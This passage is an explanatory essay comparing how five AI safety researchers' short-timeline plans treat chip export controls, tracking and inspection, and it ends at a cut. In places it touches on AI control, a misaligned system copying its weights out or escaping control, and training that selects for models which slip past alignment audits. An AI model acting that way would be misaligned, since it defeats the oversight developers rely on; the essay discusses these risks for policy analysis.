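# Compute governance in researchers' plans for short AI timelines

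## What compute controls are and which plans are compared

Compute governance means making and enforcing rules about the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). The rules cover who may own the specialised chips, how many they may own, and what they may run on them. "Compute" means both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. The rules and technical measures are called compute controls. The United States has used some of them against China since 2022, and people who study the dangers of advanced AI have proposed many more.

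During the same years, several AI safety researchers published informal plans for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, assuming it might come soon. They hold, or at least take seriously, the view called "short timelines", that an AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company will probably or plausibly exist within about three years. With so little time, they must choose whether to work first on controlling chips, making AI systems trustworthy, protecting those systems from theft, or changing how AI companies behave. Their choices depend a good deal on what they expect of timing and politics.

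### Why chips are a point of control

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer makes predictions about enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights slightly each time. This takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images, do this arithmetic well, and today's AI chips descend from them. The same kind of chip runs the finished model for its users.

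*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes the fullest case for governing AI through these chips. Its argument begins with the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which multiplies it by about 37 to 90 over 13 years. The remaining factor of several million came from spending more money on more chips. Anyone who wants to build a leading model therefore needs a great many chips, and the rest of the argument depends on this.

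Clusters of this size are hard to hide. Amazon announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Sastry and colleagues calculate would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.

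A seller or a government can also withhold chips, because a chip is a physical object that only one customer can use at a time. Algorithms are harder to withhold, because others can easily copy them once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Inspectors can also count chips and, because each type has a known speed, estimate what a cluster is able to train. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total. At full speed, a cluster at the first threshold would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model at the second. It would take longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its theoretical peak.

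Finally, very few firms make the chips. As of early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over two or three companies can therefore influence the world's supply. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties (detectable, excludable, countable and concentrated) and find that data, algorithms and human talent each fall short on most of them.

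They also acknowledge weaknesses. Satellites may find a data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are doing, and most large data centres do work unrelated to AI. The amount of training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a specialised model that needs little compute could still do great harm. Controls give the countries they target a reason to build their own chip industry and, if used carelessly, threaten privacy and concentrate power. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. This last problem is the most serious for people with short timelines, because many of them expect AI systems to start improving AI software rapidly without additional chips.

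Chip controls also restrict training more than use. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, so a thief who has the weights could do it undetected, although serving millions of users or running thousands of copies would still take a data centre. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate the development of the most advanced models as well as their deployment. A limit on who may train a dangerous model also protects much less once somebody has stolen one, so compute controls and security against theft mostly complement each other, even where a planner with limited time has to rank them.

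### The main instruments

Six instruments come up again and again in the proposals:

- Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines for making them, to certain countries, or make each sale depend on a government licence.
- Training-compute thresholds attach duties, such as notifying the government or sharing the results of safety tests, to any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations.
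- Licensing would oblige a developer to get permission before it acquires a very large amount of compute or uses it for certain purposes.
- Chip location checks tell a regulator whether an exported chip is still in the place where the buyer said it would be.
- Data-centre inspection lets officials, or inspectors from a rival state, see which machines a site holds and, with more intrusive methods, what it has been running on them.
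- Agreed caps are limits that several developers or states accept together, for instance a ceiling on the number of operations in any one training run.

Export controls are already in force. The United States imposed its main restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Chinese companies could still get around them by renting advanced American chips in a third country. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule to restrict this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

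Smugglers get around export controls on AI chips, which has prompted interest in checking where the chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress were trying in November 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill, would require a way of tracking exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, statements by the company, or signals from the chip itself. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a lay reading of the bill's March 2026 text, points out that the Commerce Department would choose among these mechanisms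 and that any one of them would satisfy the requirement, so on-site audits might never happen.

There is less experience with the other instruments. The 2023 executive order set the best-known American threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a lower one of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached the higher threshold by February 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics of licensing argue that it would shut out new competitors and encourage large companies to capture the regulator. Large-scale inspection exists mainly in proposals. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends one in which chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and submit to inspections. Caps agreed between rival states require ways for each side to check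 that the other is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods and notes that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved.

The measures on this list differ widely in how many parties must agree to them. One government can restrict its own exports, though this works better if the allies who make the machinery join in. One legislature can set a reporting threshold. A cap that binds the leading developers everywhere needs agreement from at least the United States and China, and enough trust or surveillance to keep both of them to it. Planners in this field use "political will" to mean how much governments and companies are willing to give up to reduce the risk from AI. A planner who expects little political will can still hope for export controls but will be tempted to dismiss the caps as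 unachievable.

### What compute controls compete with

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this research problem will be for systems at least as capable as the best human researchers.

AI control refers to safeguards around an AI system, such as restrictions and oversight, that are meant to prevent serious harm even if alignment has failed and the system has aims of its own. It is attractive under a short deadline because a company can get some protection without first solving alignment.

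Weight security means protecting a trained model's weights from theft by outsiders, such as criminal groups or foreign intelligence services, and from an AI system copying itself out of the company's computers. Whoever has the weights can use the model without paying to train it or having to keep the developer's safeguards on.

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what protections it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy.

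A company can do all of this immediately and on its own authority, but most compute controls need a government. This difference is important for reading the plans below, because most of them address companies.

### The five plans

The earliest plan is *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. *The Checklist* (2024) is by Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *What's the short timeline plan?*, and the safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*. The latest plan is *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

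| Author | Date of publication | Actor addressed | Expected date of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 6 June 2023 | Anyone choosing how to reduce the risk, inside or outside AI companies | None given |
| Bowman | 3 September 2024 | Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position | Probably before the end of the decade |
| Hobbhahn | Start of January 2025 | The leading AI companies | 2027 |
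| Clymer | 29 January 2025 | An imagined responsible developer, "Magma" | Within three years, so by about January 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 7 October 2025 | Governments, a leading company, or a small team inside one | Sorted by political will and lead time rather than by date |

The entries in the last column refer to different things. Bowman means an AI that could replace a person in any remote job. Hobbhahn's 2027 is his median date for an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company, and Clymer assumes that by his deadline AI could readily automate AI research and development. Only Hobbhahn and Clymer commit to a date within three years. Karnofsky gives no date, but his playbook builds on a series of posts that deliberately assume the decisive events are close, including *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022). In February 2025, Greenblatt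 put the odds of full automation of AI research at 25 to 50 percent over four to eight years, so he too was planning for an early arrival without being sure of it. His framework depends on lead time, which is how far a developer or country is ahead of its rivals and therefore how long it can slow down before they overtake it.

Unlike the much larger literature on single measures, each of these five plans covers the route from the present to some point where the main danger has passed or human researchers no longer make the decisions. A paper on interpretability or a bill on chip exports can be excellent and still leave open what anyone should do first. Writing a full plan requires weighing very different measures against each other. "End-to-end" describes some of the five better than others. Clymer follows his imagined company until AI has made its human researchers obsolete, the main developers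 have paused together, or the company has given up its place in the race. Hobbhahn stops sooner, at the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research, and trusts that this AI will help with the rest.

None of them offers a finished programme. Hobbhahn calls his post "low-effort" and says he wrote it mainly to provoke better ones. Bowman says his checklist doesn't commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would dispute at least a few of its major points. Clymer describes his plan as an informal summary of a worldview that, unlike a safety framework, nobody could enforce or use to hold a company to account. Karnofsky avoids the word "plan" because he thinks it suggests that failure is certain unless several specific things go right. He thinks the world has some chance of success even if nobody does anything special, and he offers a set of plays that each improve the odds.

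The five plans are not independent of one another. Hobbhahn thanks both Greenblatt and Clymer for comments, and cites Bowman's checklist and an earlier list of Karnofsky's as attempts he found insufficient. Clymer takes one of his central ideas, a company dropping out of the race in protest, from Greenblatt. Bowman works for Anthropic, and Karnofsky discloses that he is married to its president. If all five give compute controls the same role, that would be weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected authors.

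### How a plan can place a measure low

An author can explicitly rank one measure below others, as Hobbhahn does in saying that the second of two layers matters less than the first. Such a ranking is the clearest evidence a reader can get of where the author would put additional time or money.

An author can also include a measure in another category. Chips may then appear without their own heading, for example as one of several means of enforcing safety standards. This makes it harder to tell how much weight the author gives them, since the author may rank the category high but barely consider chips.

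An author can also make the measure conditional on events. Clymer would have his company choose a coordinated pause, meaning an agreed halt or slowdown by all the main developers, whenever one looks achievable, and choose other options otherwise. A measure that supports such a pause can therefore be the best one available or nearly useless, depending on the circumstances. Its place in the plan depends on a forecast of whether a pause is achievable, and can change with new evidence.

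Lastly, an author can leave a measure out by assuming it won't happen in time. Hobbhahn assumes, to be cautious, that no major treaty or large new law will arrive in time. This reflects the politics he expects, not a judgment about whether a treaty would be worth having. He lists good international governance among the things he hopes for but does not discuss.

Leaving the measure out does not count as a fifth way, because silence is poor evidence of what an author thinks. A plan for a company will focus on what a company can do, and Clymer says that his does not directly apply to governments. Authors also write about what they know, and Bowman warns that his job skews his list towards technical research. Short posts leave things out on purpose. Hobbhahn, for example, mentions a third, fourth and fifth layer that a great plan would contain but does not describe them.

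He knew the subject he left out, having co-authored both of the studies that Sastry and colleagues cite on how fast computing power gets cheaper. Lennart Heim, a lead author of their paper, co-wrote one of those studies with him. When a commenter objected that his post left out everything governments might do, he replied that he would love to see somebody write a version that relied mainly on governance.

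An author's other writing can also contradict the impression left by a single post. Karnofsky refers readers to a separate piece on how major governments can help. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* names Greenblatt as one of the people behind a 2026 proposal, also called Plan A, whose chip rules include the registration and inspection described above.

A plan's omission of compute controls is slightly informative when its intended readers could have acted on them. AI companies could, because they buy the chips, talk to the manufacturers and lobby governments. Clymer's plan is written for a developer and still suggests that the developer adopt and improve measures for verifying agreements, so the omissions in the other plans cannot all be explained by their intended readers.

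## Compute as an enforcement tool and as a resource: Karnofsky in 2023 and Bowman in 2024

Researchers planning for AI risk can treat computing power as something to restrict, because a developer who cannot get chips cannot train a dangerous model. They can also treat it as something a careful developer needs, because a company without enough chips falls behind and loses its chance to do safety research on the best models or to influence its rivals. The two views are compatible in principle, since a cap that binds every developer doesn't change the careful company's position relative to the others. Most actual restrictions bind some developers more than others, though, and an author whose plan depends on one company keeping up has less reason to ask for rationing.

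Karnofsky's playbook is closer to treating compute as an enforcement tool, and Bowman's checklist is closer to treating it as a resource. Neither gives chips much space, and Karnofsky's views on them are mostly in footnotes and other posts.

### Karnofsky's four categories

Since *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* is a set of plays rather than a plan, Karnofsky looks for measures that help even when they only partly succeed, help more the more they succeed, and still help if everyone neglects the others. He has opinions about which measures most need extra effort, but he doesn't rank them, and he thinks most people can reasonably choose by personal fit. Because the list is unranked, a measure's absence from it is weaker evidence of low priority than a low rank would be.

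Karnofsky's picture of success has two phases. The first is the "initial alignment problem", in which somebody has to build AI that is both safe and roughly as capable as a person. He finds it plausible that this will be trivial, or that it will be extremely hard. The second is the "deployment problem", which remains because other people can still deploy dangerous systems even after a safe method exists. He hopes that the developers of safe systems will join forces, outnumber the rest and slow or stop them, using their own AI to turn a small lead into a large one. Compute controls fit most naturally into the deployment problem, because they are a way to stop other people.

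He sorts the useful measures into four categories and describes what a small and a large success would bring in each.

| Category | Small success | Large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Modest progress gives AI systems few chances to score well in training by deceiving their supervisors, and this is enough for the first human-level systems | A cheap technique that works far beyond human ability, so that aligned systems heavily outnumber misaligned ones |
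| Standards and monitoring | Several leading companies adopt a voluntary, imperfect standard and invest more in safety | Governments turn the standard into law, and the United States enforces it abroad |
| A successful, careful AI lab | The lab pays for alignment work, sets an example in security and governance, and gives safety-minded people experience | A lead of several months, which the lab spends on automated safety research |
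| Information security | Stealing a powerful model becomes difficult and unreliable, even for a state | Little more, apart from a far-fetched case in which somebody builds an environment that can hold misaligned AI well above human ability |

No row is about chips. The closest is standards and monitoring. Karnofsky's example of a standard covers a model that seems able to replicate itself without help, which he takes to mean making thousands of copies with tens of millions of dollars to spend, and surviving an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. The developer may then neither deploy the model nor undertake any "significant scaleup" until there are strong assurances about security and alignment. To provide these, reputable outsiders try to break into the company's systems, and the company publicly explains why it believes the model is aligned. Because scaling up mostly means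 training with more compute, the rule is a conditional limit on compute, though it restricts how a developer uses its chips and not how many it owns.

Karnofsky then imagines how such a standard could become binding. A handful of companies comply voluntarily, and their demand creates a profession of auditors and test designers. When the government decides to regulate, it hires these people and copies their methods. The United States or another government then imposes the standard on the rest of the world, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare "or even more drastic measures". He thinks people are wrong to dismiss international standards just because treaties are hard to conclude, since the United States has often made other countries comply without one.

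Karnofsky leaves out export controls on chips here, though they are an obvious means of enforcement. When he published the playbook in June 2023, the United States had been withholding advanced chips from China for eight months, with no treaty and without China's permission. Export controls are much milder than cyberwarfare and fit his description well. A generous reader could count them as sanctions, but they work differently. The threat of sanctions deters a developer, whereas export controls take away some of the means to continue, which may work on a government that the threat would only annoy.

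### Whether standards slow only the cautious

Karnofsky takes seriously the objection that standards would hold back careful, law-abiding companies and let careless ones overtake them. He replies that careless companies may have trouble attracting the best staff and customers, which would slow them down or push them to adopt standards of their own, perhaps weaker ones. He also puts significant hope in regulation.

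The reply works best against a company that sells to the public and competes for well-known researchers. It works much less well against a state laboratory or a company rich enough to tolerate a bad reputation, though either would still need chips.

A footnote to the playbook gives a sharper version of the objection, from the researcher Carl Shulman. It is the only place in the post that mentions compute by name. Shulman compares AI with genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Campaigners cut the adoption of both by more than half, but the countries that carried on did not take over the world's food production. He argues that AI differs because "effective compute" grows fourfold or more every year. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm twice as efficient counts as twice the compute.

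If a defector has one sixteenth of the leading developers' resources and its effective compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches the leaders' present level in two years, because 4 × 4 = 16. Shulman says one to two years, and sooner if growth has sped up by then. Controls tight enough to hold the defector to a sixty-fourth would add a third year. In general, a defector held to 1/*R* of the leaders' resources needs log *R* / log 4 years to reach their present level. Each additional year requires controls four times as tight, so Shulman concludes that this kind of regulation provides only a limited delay. He still thinks an extra 3, 6 or 12 months would be worthwhile, since researchers might get alignment to work in that time. Karnofsky calls the comment reasonable.

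The calculation assumes that a control reduces the defector's resources once and does not change how fast they grow. But part of that growth comes from buying more chips every year, so a lasting restriction on chips would also lower the growth rate. If the defector's effective compute only doubled each year, the sixteenfold gap would take four years to close instead of two. A bad reputation among customers would slow growth less. Export controls therefore look more effective than standards, which look weak under this calculation, as long as growth depends on chips as well as algorithms.

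The early steps of Karnofsky's story about standards have largely happened. Anthropic (2026), which explains a rewrite of the company's safety policy, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version in September 2023, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. It also reports that government has moved slowly and that, as of February 2026, discussion of safety had gained no meaningful traction at the federal level. The large success that Karnofsky described depended most on the federal government, which alone could have threatened other countries with sanctions or cyberwarfare.

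### Chips in Karnofsky's other posts

For more on governments, the playbook refers readers to Karnofsky's *How major governments can help with the most important century* (February 2023). Its text doesn't mention chips either. Most forms of government involvement make Karnofsky nervous. He thinks governments find it harder than companies to drop a rule that no longer makes sense, and are too inclined to see AI as a race against other countries. His first suggestion is to avoid premature action. The concrete measure he likes best is gathering intelligence on other countries' AI capabilities, because it would show whether there was a danger to respond to and prevent a race based on false fears. He also wants governments to fund alignment research, strengthen security at AI companies and keep their options open for later monitoring and regulation.

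As an example of keeping options open, Karnofsky links to a piece in Slow Boring, a newsletter by the journalist Matthew Yglesias. This is apparently Yglesias (2022), *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, which is about chips. Yglesias observes that AI companies skip precautions, such as keeping their computers off the internet, because a less careful rival would overtake any company that took them. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone, but an American rule would not bind Chinese companies. Yglesias proposes using ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, a technology that took the company 17 years and $9 billion to develop, because a regulator with leverage over ASML would have leverage over both countries. If this is the piece he meant, Karnofsky had read the case for chip controls by early 2023 and thought of them as an option for governments to preserve.

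Karnofsky had already gone further in the notes to a 2022 scenario, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. He uses "nearcast" to mean working through strategic questions on the assumption that the decisive events come soon, in a world much like today's. In the scenario, an imaginary company called Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. (The name comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Clymer later used it for his own imaginary developer.) Magma faces what Karnofsky calls action risk, the risk that its own system turns out to be misaligned and escapes its control. It also faces inaction risk, the risk that somebody less careful builds the same thing if Magma holds back.

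Alongside Magma, Karnofsky imagines an International AI Agency that tracks the most powerful AI projects and tries to shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body. Chips appear only in the footnotes about the agency. He suggests there that large compute providers could give preference to developers the agency endorses. AI chips could also have built-in features that let others monitor their use or even switch them off. Rival parties could grant each other access to these features, somewhat as members of the Treaty on Open Skies could fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In a later note, he suggests the same chip features as a "speculative" aid in an emergency where governments have to suppress dangerous AI by cyberattack or the threat of military force.

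So Karnofsky knew about specific compute controls well before he wrote the playbook, but he doesn't explain why he left them out of the four categories. He may have left them out because he expects alignment to come first. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* suggests that Magma's AI systems, once they are safe, could help companies and governments design ways to monitor each other without exposing trade secrets, and could then help detect violations. If AI will do much of the work of building the inspection system, it makes sense to align the AI first. But this order uses up Magma's lead. Six months to two years may be enough to align a system, have it design a monitoring scheme and persuade governments to install it. If the lead is only a few weeks, rivals would build the systems the scheme was meant to detect before it was in place.

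In *We're not ready* (2023), published a few months after the playbook, Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent and says the world could not realistically be ready by then. If everyone shared his views, he says, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. It would cover work on more capable AI, work on the algorithms that contribute most to it, and production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips. He thinks decades of pauses and small steps forward might be appropriate.

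He is much less sure about a partial pause, partly because of hardware. If a ban stops large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, developers can use the accumulated chips and better algorithms when the ban ends. Progress could then be far faster than if nobody had paused. By this argument, a threshold on training compute is safer when combined with a limit on chip production, and might do harm without one. Yet, with very low confidence, he would still consider it "probably a good thing" if the US legislature, with broad public support, banned training runs larger than those used for the best existing models, even if the ban did nothing about hardware. It would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He would consider it bad to impose a similar pause through an executive order that would likely be reversed at the next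 change of government.

One commenter doubted that the public would accept a halt to hardware, since one lasting more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia. Another replied that the effect on these companies depends on the policy's design, and that requiring chips with built-in monitoring might even help existing manufacturers keep their lead. Their disagreement is about political will, as is the difference between Karnofsky's ideal pause, which includes chip limits, and his playbook of what people could usefully work on, which omits them.

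### Bowman's three chapters

Bowman organises *The Checklist* by how capable Anthropic's best models are. In the first chapter, "Preparation", the models cannot yet do all the jobs that a person can do remotely. In the second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", they are starting to be able to, and they greatly speed up research on AI capabilities and safety, while people can still roughly follow what they do. By the third, "Life after TAI" (transformative AI), they are broadly superhuman and act faster than anyone can keep up with. Bowman expects most of the work to fall in the first chapter.

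Bowman discusses compute under the first item in that chapter, "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities". He writes that if Anthropic fails to find enough compute, botches a major training run or misses an important new method, it will have lost most of its opportunity to contribute to safety. He calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority in Chapter 1", subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. The list includes no proposal to limit anyone's chips.

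Bowman gives several reasons for wanting to keep up, including that safety researchers need the best models to study and that a company at the frontier can show its competitors that strict rules are workable. Clymer similarly tells his imaginary developer to scale aggressively at first. Karnofsky's careful lab rests on the same reasoning, but he calls support for such a lab the trickiest measure on his list and the one that could do most harm. He points out that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company can always argue that it must move fast now to be in a position to do good later, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders mean it. This is a good objection to Bowman's ordering, because a checklist that starts with staying in the race also needs to specify when to drop out.

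The priority on keeping up also affects which compute controls a company like Anthropic could welcome. Export controls that hold back Chinese developers improve its relative position, while an agreed cap on all the leading developers would leave it roughly unchanged. A licensing scheme that delayed Anthropic's next cluster by a year would, by Bowman's account, nearly end the company's usefulness. These points are not in the checklist, but they follow from treating a shortage of compute as a way to fail.

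Much of the first chapter is technical. Bowman wants to align early systems well enough to get useful research out of them. He also wants progress on AI control, which he thinks may matter as much as alignment at this stage because progress on it is easier to measure. Interpretability research, which tries to read a model's goals from its internal workings, would provide some of the evidence. Bowman thinks the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic cannot directly address is the lack of outside organisations trusted widely enough to judge whether a developer's system is safe. He wants such organisations to judge a company's arguments about safety, though they could also inspect how it uses its compute.

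The first two chapters both cover the security of model weights, which must get stricter as the models become more valuable. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third level is not far from good industry practice. The fourth, for the first transformative systems, should stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and Bowman thinks this is about as much as the company can do without seriously hampering its own research. In the second chapter, he expects such models to be among the most sought-after resources in history. They would then need the fifth level, which has to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states and may require cutting computers off from outside networks.

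Weight security does not stop a rival from training an equally capable model itself. The checklist's responses to that possibility are better safety standards for the whole industry, stronger defences in society at large and a frontier company that sets a good example.

In "Preparing to Pause or De-Deploy", late in the first chapter, Bowman writes that if making such systems safe proves extremely difficult, Anthropic must be able to stop developing and deploying new frontier models until it has adequate safeguards, and that it may have to wait indefinitely. He admits that this could threaten the company's survival but argues that good preparation might let it recover. The third chapter sets no goals. Bowman hopes that by then the company will already have made its most important decisions or governments will be responsible for them. If Anthropic still has any to make, it should help to place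 them with institutions that have the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

### An exit plan that buys time

Greenblatt, who later built his own framework around lead time and political will, raised two main objections in a long comment on the checklist. One was that the strongest security came too late. He argued that AI that makes researchers more than five times as productive is already worth a top-priority attack by a foreign state, so a company needs protection against such attacks when the first transformative systems arrive. He considered extreme security at that point the most important thing to work on if timelines are short.

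He also objected that the plan has no clear exit. As he read it, Anthropic solves alignment more or less perfectly and then hands over to the government. He worried that the government would by default build wildly superhuman AI as fast as possible, which he considered much more dangerous than AI at the level of the best human experts.

Greenblatt proposed stopping at that level for a while. Developers would first use their systems for research under strict safeguards, without trusting them, and then rule out serious misalignment. Eventually they would have AI that makes human researchers obsolete and that people can safely defer to, even on hard questions where nobody can check the answer. After that, he wanted more than three years before anyone had to build something substantially smarter to stay competitive. The trusted systems could use that time to work out how to align their successors,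 or to argue for waiting longer. He imagined the whole dangerous period lasting five to ten years.

Greenblatt turned to compute controls because rivals would also have to wait. He wanted to spend vast amounts of AI labour on making coordination easier, through better satellite tracking of data centres, better verification, rewards for countries that join and perhaps penalties for those that do not. As in Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems would do much of the work to build the controls. Unlike Bowman's checklist, Greenblatt's plan gives the controls a definite purpose, which is a delay of several years. He conceded that his proposal also has a gap. When asked how developers would make such AI systems trustworthy enough, he said that there were no amazing ideas and that the main plan was to do a huge amount of research with AI's help.

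Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was blunter. He compared Bowman's chapters to the business plan of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters who have only a question mark between collecting underpants and making a profit. He wrote that the checklist amounts to doing the safety work properly, without explaining how to do it or why it would be enough. He also doubted that safeguards could contain a sufficiently capable system that people wanted to use. Still, he thought the world would be in a vastly better position if somebody carried out Bowman's list. The gnomes comparison is fairer to the second chapter, where Bowman leaves most of the alignment of superhuman AI to automated researchers, than to the first, which names many lines of research.

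Bowman filled part of the gap in 2025 with *Putting up Bumpers*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. He assumes that models able to automate much of AI research are plausibly a couple of years away and that nobody will understand alignment deeply by then, so he recommends organised trial and error. The developer trains a model and audits it for signs of misalignment with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods. If any signs appear, the developer finds the likely cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. The developer also keeps watching for signs after release.

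Bowman explains that each repetition of the method favours models that get past the tests, whether or not they are aligned. He thinks a developer with many good and varied tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three tests, a handful of rounds could produce a dangerous model that the tests can no longer detect. He expects the method to start failing once systems are substantially smarter than people.

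This post contains no compute controls either, but they might provide conditions that Bowman's plan needs and does not create. He writes that if alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, the plan works only when competition and regulation leave developers as much time as they need. He also says that how thoroughly a developer should investigate a warning sign depends on whether others are already taking much greater risks. Compute matters as a resource too, because the most promising ways to align a model may require huge amounts of it.

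### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In 2024 Bowman could point to one commitment that would allow more time, at least inside his own company. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. From October 2024, the policy required a full round of testing whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model.

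The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic thus uses Bowman's reason for keeping up as an argument against pausing. The policy separates what the whole industry ought to do from what Anthropic will do regardless of others. Anthropic says the situation it describes had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

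Anthropic also gives practical reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would produce clear evidence, which would persuade governments to act. The evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Politics had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards envisaged for later models might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Greenblatt wanted this level of security in place for the first transformative systems.

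Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in a field such as AI.

- It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
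- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay for as long as it takes to match them.

Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, which is what authors with short timelines mostly fear. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The pause Bowman wanted to prepare for is therefore still possible, but outsiders can no longer count on it.

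Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Karnofsky disagrees, though he has a large personal stake because he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He helped invent such policies in 2023 and says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He doesn't think it's good for responsible developers to slow down when others won't, although he can imagine a future in which stopping to sound the alarm would be the best option left.

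Karnofsky's view of security has also changed. In the playbook, he wrote that it was probably feasible to make stealing model weights difficult and unreliable for a state. By 2026 he no longer found it obvious that protecting weights was the best use of a security team. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would within two years reach the level at which the old policy was generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect.

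The new commitments depend on how far ahead Anthropic is and how careful its competitors are, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to judge either. Data centre inspections could show how many chips a rival has and whether a very large training run is under way, but not how safe the resulting model is. The policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers and that governments harmonise their rules, but it doesn't ask for such inspections.

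## Planning as if nobody will stop: Hobbhahn's two-layer plan

Anthropic's revised policy does not promise a delay in a close race against careless rivals. Marius Hobbhahn wrote a plan for such a race a little over a year before Anthropic published that policy. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, he imagines a company telling him that it fully believes it will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. By AGI he means, roughly, an AI that can replace one of the company's top researchers. The company will carry out whatever plan he gives it, but it won't accept a delay of more than three months. He wants to have the best possible plan ready.

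Hobbhahn argues that anyone who gives his dates more than about a 10 percent chance of being right should want a plan for them. The post is therefore a contingency plan, and its omissions depend on the scenario he chose, in which time is short and nobody is willing to stop.

### Two minimum goals

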